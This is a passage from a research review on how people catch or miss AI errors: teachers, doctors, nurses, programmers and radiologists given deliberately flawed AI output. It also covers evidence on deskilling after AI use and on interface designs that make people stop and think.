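A teacher who left the mark unchanged would have been three points off, so when the mark was too low, teachers removed about half of the error on average. When they thought the low mark came from an AI, they ended up 0.30 points, or 22%, further from the fair mark, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. The AI label made no clear difference when the mark was too high, but teachers were further from the fair mark than when it was too low, whatever the label.

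This is a cleaner test of deference to AI than most, because only the label changed. Teachers saw no fluent explanation that might have persuaded them, and they could have found the right mark by counting the correct answers. The result suggests that an AI's authority can discourage people from correcting it, but only for errors in one direction.

The reason is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an AI look competent, and in their statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the marker's ability account for most of the effect. But they asked for those ratings only after teachers had chosen a mark. They also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

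Teachers might catch fewer or more errors in real marking than in this exercise. They rarely have a list that shows which answers are right, so errors would be harder to see. But these teachers marked one imaginary student's work in return for a 50-cent donation to charity, and they might have taken more care over a student they knew.

### Doctors and nurses with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which included reasoning as well as a conclusion. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of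 the six cases.

Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the flawed-advice group. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which the flawed-advice group received sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the adjusted difference of 14 points in reasoning scores would have been about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors could not have been misled by it.

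The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not that they would have done better alone. Other research suggests they would have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below what they achieved without AI.

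Nurses have the different task of noticing when a patient is getting worse. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested three AI tools meant to help them recognise emergencies, which combined predictions and explanations in different ways. According to TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), more than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed ten historical patient cases. Their judgements improved when the AI's predictions were accurate and became much worse when the predictions were badly wrong.

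Morey and colleagues used Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with a tool across cases that range from easy to very hard for the tool. An average over typical cases would hide how badly nurses do when the AI fails. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports the argument behind the method, that hospitals need to know what the person and the machine can do together. Testing the algorithm alone shows how often it is wrong, but not how many of its errors nurses will catch.

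### Where programmers lose an error

Most of these studies record whether someone caught an error but not what went wrong when they missed it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) followed the process step by step. In the study, 36 people used a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits programs on its own, to complete six short Python programming tasks. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

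In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a club member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example in the instructions would not reveal the error, nor would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. To correct the error through testing, a person had to suspect this kind of problem, run a test that exposed it, understand the result and repair the code.

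The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a hidden defect.

| Stage | Tasks that got this far | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden defect | 71 | – |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 31 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised what the evidence showed | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 4 |

Participants fixed two more defects without testing for a specific risk, which brought the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those they ran only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.

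Participants missed far more defects by not checking for a relevant risk than at any later step. If they had checked for one in all 71 tasks and then succeeded at their usual rate, they would have fixed about 46 defects. If they had checked only as often as they did but made no mistakes afterward, they would have fixed 40, plus the two they found by other means. The estimate of 46 is optimistic, because people who did not think of a relevant risk might also have struggled with the later steps. Still, a tool that helps people work out what could be wrong seems more promising than one that only urges them to check.

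Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which a defect survived, so their ratings gave little sign that they had missed anything. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing. The longer times don't prove that slowing down would have helped, because fixing a defect also takes time.

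Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat related to whether they caught the defect. Of the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, ten rated their checking as more thorough on the task where they caught it. People seemed to know when they had checked less than usual, but they were no less sure of the result.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a reviewer would normally see. The doctors given flawed advice received it in half their cases, and every teacher saw a wrong mark. As an AI improves, its remaining errors become harder to catch.

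One is that an objection is less likely to be right when errors are rarer, as the break-even sums showed. Reviewer A from those sums, using the threshold for objecting that gives the most right answers, would catch about 70% of errors if half the answers were wrong, 20% if a fifth were wrong, 5% if a tenth were wrong and only 1% if a twentieth were wrong. The reviewer's ability to recognise an error is the same in all four cases.

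The other reason is that people check less carefully when they rarely find errors. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors will find one in about every 50 answers if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and one in every five if it is wrong half the time. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 paper "Falling Asleep at the Wheel" found evidence of reduced effort before chatbots became common. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications, some with a more accurate AI and some with a less accurate one. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, followed its recommendations more readily and made less accurate assessments.

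A sensible change of threshold can't explain why recruiters with the better AI were less accurate. They should have been more accurate if they treated it the same way as the worse one, so they must have stopped doing something useful. They may have decided that the effort wasn't worth it, but their employers would have paid for a better AI and received worse decisions.

Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that a single success by an AI agent may be enough to make people relax. In some tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the automatic checks. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after such a failure, but in one of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

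This is the only direct evidence here that attention fades after success with a language model, and it is weak. The 11 cases came from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, people caught about 39% of hidden defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards, so seeing failures did not make them more careful for long, if at all.

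The catch rates in these studies may therefore be higher than in everyday work, where a reviewer might approve dozens of sound answers before seeing a bad one. They may also be lower, because real reviewers have more at stake and may know the material better. Reliance drills, which plant errors for reviewers to find, would measure the everyday rate directly, and might also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common.

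### When expertise protects

Knowledge of the subject usually helps. In the coding study, self-described beginners at Python fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but radiologists show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

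| Radiologist's experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestions were correct, but when they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found an even stronger benefit from training among radiologists who assessed written breast-imaging cases, but it included only 20 residents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

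Experts are better protected from AI errors because they can reach an answer that conflicts with the AI's. They need to keep their skills to do this, and working with AI may weaken those skills. Some endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, found fewer growths without AI after they had worked with it than before.

Expertise helps less when reviewers miss errors for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. The Greek teachers only had to count correct answers, so knowing the subject gave them no special advantage. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, most of the harm from the better AI occurred among the more experienced recruiters. They had more judgement of their own to contribute, so they lost more when they stopped using it.

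Knowing AI well is also a poor substitute for knowing the work. Experience with AI agents did not predict who found the hidden defects in code, and the doctors in Pakistan followed bad advice despite their course on AI. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who rated their technological skills highly, but no clear effect on those who rated them lower. The difference between the two groups is uncertain, so this result does not show that technical confidence makes people worse reviewers.

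Specialists can also recognise a poor answer without being able to give a better one. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases before and after seeing a model's output. When the output was misleading, their diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse, even though they tended to rate such output as neutral or poor. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help, though the estimates are extremely imprecise.

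### Cases in which help improved checking

Help seems to work better when it points to where an error might be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, based on the judgements of three other models. They scored significantly higher than doctors who saw the advice alone. Doctors could use the ratings to decide which recommendations to examine more closely, which a general warning would not let them do.

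AI can also critique other AI output. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 OpenAI study of CriticGPT, a model that looks for mistakes in code. Individual reviewers did better with CriticGPT than without it, but no better than the model alone. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

People can learn to check better even without extra help from an AI. Participants in the coding study saw the results of their first three tasks before they started the next three, and some were surprised that they had missed something. They fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often in both rounds, but were more likely to recognise a defect in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group that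 continued without seeing its results.

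## Do people reason less well once the AI is taken away?

If using AI weakens the knowledge that helps experts catch its errors, people may catch fewer errors the longer they use it. The experiments with planted errors can't test this because they measured people while the AI was available. Someone who copies a chatbot's wrong answer may reason well without it an hour later. To find an effect that remains after the AI is gone, researchers have to take it away and compare its users with similar people who never had it.

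When AI users do worse than other people after the AI is taken away, they may have lost a skill, missed the practice through which the others learned it, or kept the skill but given up sooner. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a doctor who can no longer recognise a growth needs retraining, but one who has only stopped looking carefully may just need more motivation.

### Giving up sooner

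*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, which measured how many problems people solved and how many they skipped. In the first experiment, participants did 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a sign of giving up.

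The second experiment added a short pretest, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admission test. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had AI.

| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
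| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in problems solved are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. The differences in skipping are 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42, and the 0.10 in the second experiment could be due to chance.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could meet that threshold without understanding fractions. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment excluded people based on the pretest instead, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

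Skipping accounts for about half of the gap in each experiment and wrong answers for the rest, so giving up is only part of the explanation. In the first experiment, the share of problems skipped was nine percentage points higher in the AI group, and the share answered wrongly was about eight points higher. The wrong answers don't prove a loss of skill, because people also make mistakes when they rush. The group without AI had also just practised on a dozen problems and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake. Missing this practice is a more plausible explanation for the AI users' errors than forgetting how to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour.

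After the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. Hints may be harmless, but people chose how to use the AI, so the AI may not explain the difference. The 12% who said they had ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it, although both groups had worked without help. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated from the start, and people who asked for answers may have been less so. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy problems could have missed such differences.

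Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder than before. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Either could make someone give up on a check too early, but the experiments tested neither explanation.

### Learning something new with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how people learn a new skill. They gave 52 regular users of the programming language Python up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

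The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, a gap of about 15 percentage points or 0.74 standard deviations. Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and explain faults in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, but the result makes sense because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them themselves.

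Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four people who had the assistant write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to find or fix their bugs averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the scores may reflect differences between the programmers more than the effects of the approaches.

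Beginners don't always learn less with AI. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), people who had trained with a code generator did at least as well as people who had trained without one when both groups were tested without it a week later.

The effect may also depend on how much a person uses the AI. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), 132 people solved puzzles by using clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask an "AI" for help, and then alone again. The "AI" was a program that revealed the correct position of either one object or three, and it was never wrong. The 24 heaviest users later placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for non-users with similar starting scores. The heaviest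 users also took 116 seconds per puzzle, while those non-users took 78. Light users did about as well as matched non-users.

Heavy users may have asked for help because they were learning slowly, and matching on starting scores would not reveal this. The randomly assigned groups differed less. People who could have three positions revealed ended up about level with people who had no help. Those who could have only one revealed did somewhat worse, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

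Help that revealed three positions may still have widened the gap between strong and weak solvers. In the final round, the stronger half of the group that got this help placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute, and the weaker half placed 2.63. In the group that got no help, the figures were 4.82 and 3.36. Each average comes from only about 20 people.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with 124 people in which the researchers charged for each request for help and varied the price. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, and the number of requests made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for that share. Final accuracy was almost the same whether people had cheap help, expensive help or none, but those who had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle,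 compared with 92 for those who had none.

### A month of checking the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people over three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot could search the web and argued for the right answer. The researchers had removed the items it got wrong in testing.

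The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But on the new items at the end of each session, people were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Both of these tests came straight after a conversation with the chatbot, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the drop as a fall from before the study started. On the items judged at the start of each session, accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance.

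If people had lost the ability to spot fakes, they should have done clearly worse at the start of the last session too. Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the decline, and that people partly recovered between sessions. Nobody did the three sessions without a chatbot, so boredom with the task may also have contributed. The MIT Media Lab's project page is more cautious than the paper's title, and says people did not necessarily get better and some got worse.

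Rani and colleagues also examined how the chatbot's behaviour correlated with people's ability to detect fakes. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions did better at the start of sessions (a correlation of 0.46). People did worse if it gave away the answer immediately (−0.31) or compared the story with known facts (−0.40). During the conversations, guiding questions were weakly correlated with lower accuracy. Valdemar Danry, who co-led the study, told MIT News that chatbots that ask questions are better at teaching people to judge for themselves than chatbots that supply answers.

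The correlations only weakly support that advice. The chatbot reinforced correct first answers and argued against wrong ones, so people who were good at spotting fakes had different conversations from people who were bad at it. That difference could produce the correlations even if nobody learned anything. The researchers also examined many types of behaviour, and some would probably have correlated with accuracy by chance.

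### Endoscopists after AI arrived

The most widely reported evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopies at four Polish clinics, where doctors looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

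The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians become less skilled after using AI.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the fall in detection rates, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the records didn't capture. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls,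 as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck.

When doctors used the AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing AI-assisted performance with unaided performance that had already declined. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

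In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, questioned whether doctors with about 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Osmani suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues later called the study "hypothesis-generating". A trial could come closer to settling the cause by giving AI to some randomly chosen clinics and comparing unaided detection there with unaided detection at the other clinics over the same months.

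A Norwegian study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a different measure from the one in the Polish study. That share was 29.7% before the AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed.

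When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. But the experienced Norwegian doctors had found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced ones did find more with AI, but they were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

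### Essays and brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, became famous for suggesting that AI use builds up "cognitive debt". Its 54 participants wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while the researchers used EEG to record electrical activity at the scalp. ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain vary together. In a fourth session, 18 people switched conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT had weaker connectivity when writing without tools than people who had practised writing without it.

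Liu and colleagues cite the preprint as an example of evidence from a small sample. Only its fourth session, with 18 people in two groups, tests for effects that last after AI use. Practice could explain the difference between the groups, because the former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the experiment, while the others had already done so three times.

Critics have also questioned the interpretation of the EEG results. Someone who has ChatGPT write part of an essay does less composing, so one would expect their brain activity to differ while they use it. Weaker connectivity does not mean that a person reasons badly or that ChatGPT has damaged their brain. The preprint is stronger evidence that people put less effort into an essay when a chatbot helps write it than that they think less well afterwards.

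### Does it matter how people do without AI?

The usability expert Jakob Nielsen (2026), in *UX Roundup*, thinks this research is wrong to test people without AI. He calls the experiments "confiscation studies" because the researchers give people a tool, take it away and blame the tool when they do worse. Calculators made it less important to add long numbers by hand, and Nielsen expects professionals to have AI for every task. He would rather measure how well people direct and correct an AI while using it.

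Nielsen is right that some skills are not worth keeping. If a person with AI always gets the right answer, it hardly matters that they would be slower alone. But language models still make mistakes, which calculators almost never do. Nielsen writes that jobs depend on whether a person can read a budget and "spot the line that's wrong". To do that, they need some idea of what the right line would look like, and people learn much of that by doing the work.

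Shen and Tamkin's debugging result supports this reply, since much of the work of checking an AI's code is finding faults in it. So do the studies in which experienced radiologists and programmers caught more of an AI's errors than beginners did. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that doctors will practise some tasks less as AI takes them over. They call this "skill reallocation" and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or misleading. AI tools do sometimes become unavailable, and Catherine Menon, a computer scientist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, gives the example of a cyberattack.

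However, none of these studies tested the reply directly. To do that, researchers would need to have some people use a good AI for months while others worked without it, then give both groups an AI that makes mistakes and compare how often they caught its mistakes and how often they overruled it when it was right. Regular users might do worse because they had practised less, or better because they had learned where the AI tends to fail. Solving a fraction problem and noticing a mistake in someone else's solution require much of the same knowledge, but a person can be better at one than the other.

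### How long does the effect last?

The clearest randomised evidence covers only minutes, because Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and both puzzle experiments tested people almost immediately after they had used the AI. In the news study, the decline was clear only straight after people had talked to the chatbot, and at least part of it seems to have reversed after two weeks without the chatbot. The fall among Polish endoscopists appeared over three months, but they had not stopped using AI.

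Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT did worse than other students on a surprise test of the same material 45 days later. This shows that they remembered less of the material, but not that they had become worse at reasoning in general.

The only long-term evidence is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite programming competitions. People who are improving slowly may turn to AI more, so it is unclear whether AI use caused the slower growth.

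*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found people's unaided ability to be flat or reduced after they use AI, but that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. AI companies have usage records from far more people than any experiment could recruit, but these records don't show what those people could do without AI.

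## Does making people stop and think help?

If an instant answer removes people's chance to notice a mistake, designers can try to restore that chance with cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before accepting advice. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists interrupt routine decisions and doctors may have to name another possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

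In their 2021 paper "To Trust or to Think", Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Some people had to make their own decision before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately got a suggestion and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would drop the most effective designs. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

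Forcing steps differ in when they act, and so in which warning signal they could bring back.

| When the step acts | What the person has to do | Signal it could bring back |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's answer appears | Answer first, wait, or earn access by starting the work | A view of one's own, which a wrong answer would contradict |
| While the answer is on the screen | Ask for it in pieces, or read it under restrictions | The effort of fitting the pieces together, which can expose a gap |
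| Before accepting the answer | Give a reason, predict what would happen if part of it failed, or name an assumption | Doubt, when no good reason comes to mind |

### Thinking first or only waiting

In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate how readily people accept a chatbot's answer when they ask for it before thinking. Answering first may also make people stubborn, since people in the datasets of Berger and colleagues mostly kept their first answers and so missed good advice.

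A delay gives people time to form a view, but they may not use it. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested whether a delay is enough or whether people have to do some of the work themselves. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. Some had no AI and some had an ordinary chatbot. Others used Engage-to-Unlock, a chatbot that acted only as a tutor until their draft contained a position and at least one supporting claim, after which it would write text for them. A time-matched group also started with the tutor, but each member got the writing function after the same delay as someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, whatever they had written by then.

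Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Four were sound, and the other four misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support.

| | Flaws noticed | Flaws noticed and correctly classified | Minutes spent writing | Minutes spent judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | – | 22.6 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 49% | 38% | 23.3 | 22.2 |
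| Engage-to-Unlock | 49% | 44% | 28.0 | 17.4 |
| Time-matched | 53% | 45% | 27.6 | 20.3 |

People who had to earn access noticed the same share of flaws as people with the ordinary chatbot. They correctly identified the kind of flaw for 90% of the flaws they noticed, compared with 78% for people with the ordinary chatbot. Across all the flawed passages, including those where they missed the flaw, the figures were 44% and 38%. That difference could be due to chance, and the time-matched group did just as well.

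Engage-to-Unlock therefore did not help people catch more errors. People using it spent almost five minutes more writing and almost five minutes less judging the passages than people with the ordinary chatbot. Su and colleagues suggest that people who had worked out a position knew the sources better by the time they judged the passages. The time-matched group wrote for about as long but spent almost three minutes more on the passages, which makes it less likely that people using Engage-to-Unlock hurried because they had a longer writing task.

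The comparison between earning access and waiting for it is weaker than it looks. Su and colleagues recruited the time-matched group later, so people were not randomly assigned to it. Thirty-four of its 94 members never got the writing function, 14 of them because of a faulty timer. Members could also talk to the tutor throughout, so they were not simply waiting. Still, the two groups did differ as the researchers intended. Of the 60 people who got the writing function after a fixed delay, only 22 had met the Engage-to-Unlock standard by then, and 16 had not written a word.

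The tutor and the delay may have been enough to reduce copying. Text from the chatbot made up 47% of the average essay in the ordinary-chatbot group, 27% in the Engage-to-Unlock group and 25% in the time-matched group. Fewer than half of the people who earned the writing function used it.

Delaying access to the AI can also do harm when people are in a hurry. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) in which early access to an LLM helped people think critically under time pressure, but could make them do worse when they had enough time.

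### Answers in pieces

Another approach is to let people use the AI from the start but restrict each exchange. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, asked 24 people to write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words each. They wrote one without AI, one with an ordinary chatbot and six with chatbots that each had a different friction. After each paragraph, they rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

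| Version | What it did | Average sense of ownership (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Answered at once | 2.0 |
| Hold Reveal | Showed the answer only while the person held down four keys | 3.0 |
| User Echo | Made the person draft a response before it replied | 3.0 |
| Timer Lockout | Showed the answer for 15 seconds at a time | 3.2 |
| Less is More | Replied with one sentence per turn | 3.4 |
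| Think Multiplier | Required at least 20 words and replied with about half as many as the person wrote | 3.9 |
| Elenchus | Replied only with questions | 4.3 |
| No AI | – | 4.7 |

Every friction made people feel more involved, and all but User Echo helped them remember what they had written. With the ordinary chatbot, people recalled only 38% of their paragraph at the end of the session, compared with 88% when they had written it alone. User Echo comes closest to having people answer first. Chen and Gero suggest that it didn't improve recall because, after people gave their own view, the chatbot still supplied finished prose that they could adopt.

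Chen and Gero did not test whether anyone caught an error. Better memory might help people catch errors, because someone who has forgotten what they wrote can't notice that it conflicts with something they read later. But people can remember a false statement as easily as a true one. The ownership ratings are even weaker evidence about accuracy, since people can feel strong ownership of a mistake.

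Showing people an answer in pieces may be more useful if they have to work out what comes next. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) had people learn programming concepts with different techniques and then extend similar code by hand. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the most effective technique was "Lead and Reveal", in which learners reason through a solution step by step before seeing all of it.

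Some tutoring chatbots go further and withhold full solutions. *Designing Against Deskilling* describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, in which high-school students practised mathematics with ChatGPT. Those with unrestricted access did worse on a later exam than students who had practised without AI. A version that steered students towards hints prevented this loss but did not raise scores above those of students without AI. Like the programming study, this experiment measured what people had learned, which they may need to catch errors later.

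### Giving a reason before accepting

The best evidence that making people stop and think helps them catch errors comes from an experiment by Tao and colleagues in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws: one cited an invented or misapplied theory, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results and one proposed a structure that did not suit the assignment. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, a randomly chosen half had to write a brief reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, and the rest only had to choose.

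| | Choice only | Choice and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions rejected (catch rate) | 35% | 59% |
| Sound suggestions rejected (false overrule rate) | 19% | 14% |
| Discrimination (d′), approximate | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who wrote reasons rejected many more of the flawed suggestions. They did not reject more of the sound ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. Making a separate decision on each suggestion did not seem to help by itself. In a third group, students could accept the whole list at once, and 32% did, about the same as the 31% who approved all eight suggestions one at a time.

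It is unclear why writing a reason helped. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, those who wrote reasons typically took about five minutes and the others about two, so the extra time alone might explain the benefit. Being asked for reasons may also have led students to suspect that some suggestions were bad. To separate these explanations, Tao and colleagues propose adding a group with a writing task of similar length that does not involve judging the suggestions.

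Many of the reasons students gave were weak. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some rejected a flawed suggestion without seeing what was wrong with it. The most common reason for rejecting the suggestion with the dubious theory was that the theory contradicted the student's argument or was irrelevant to it. Twenty-four students gave this reason, and 18 of them gave no other. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was true. Those 18 might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their side. These results fit the view that people notice a conflict with their beliefs more readily than an error.

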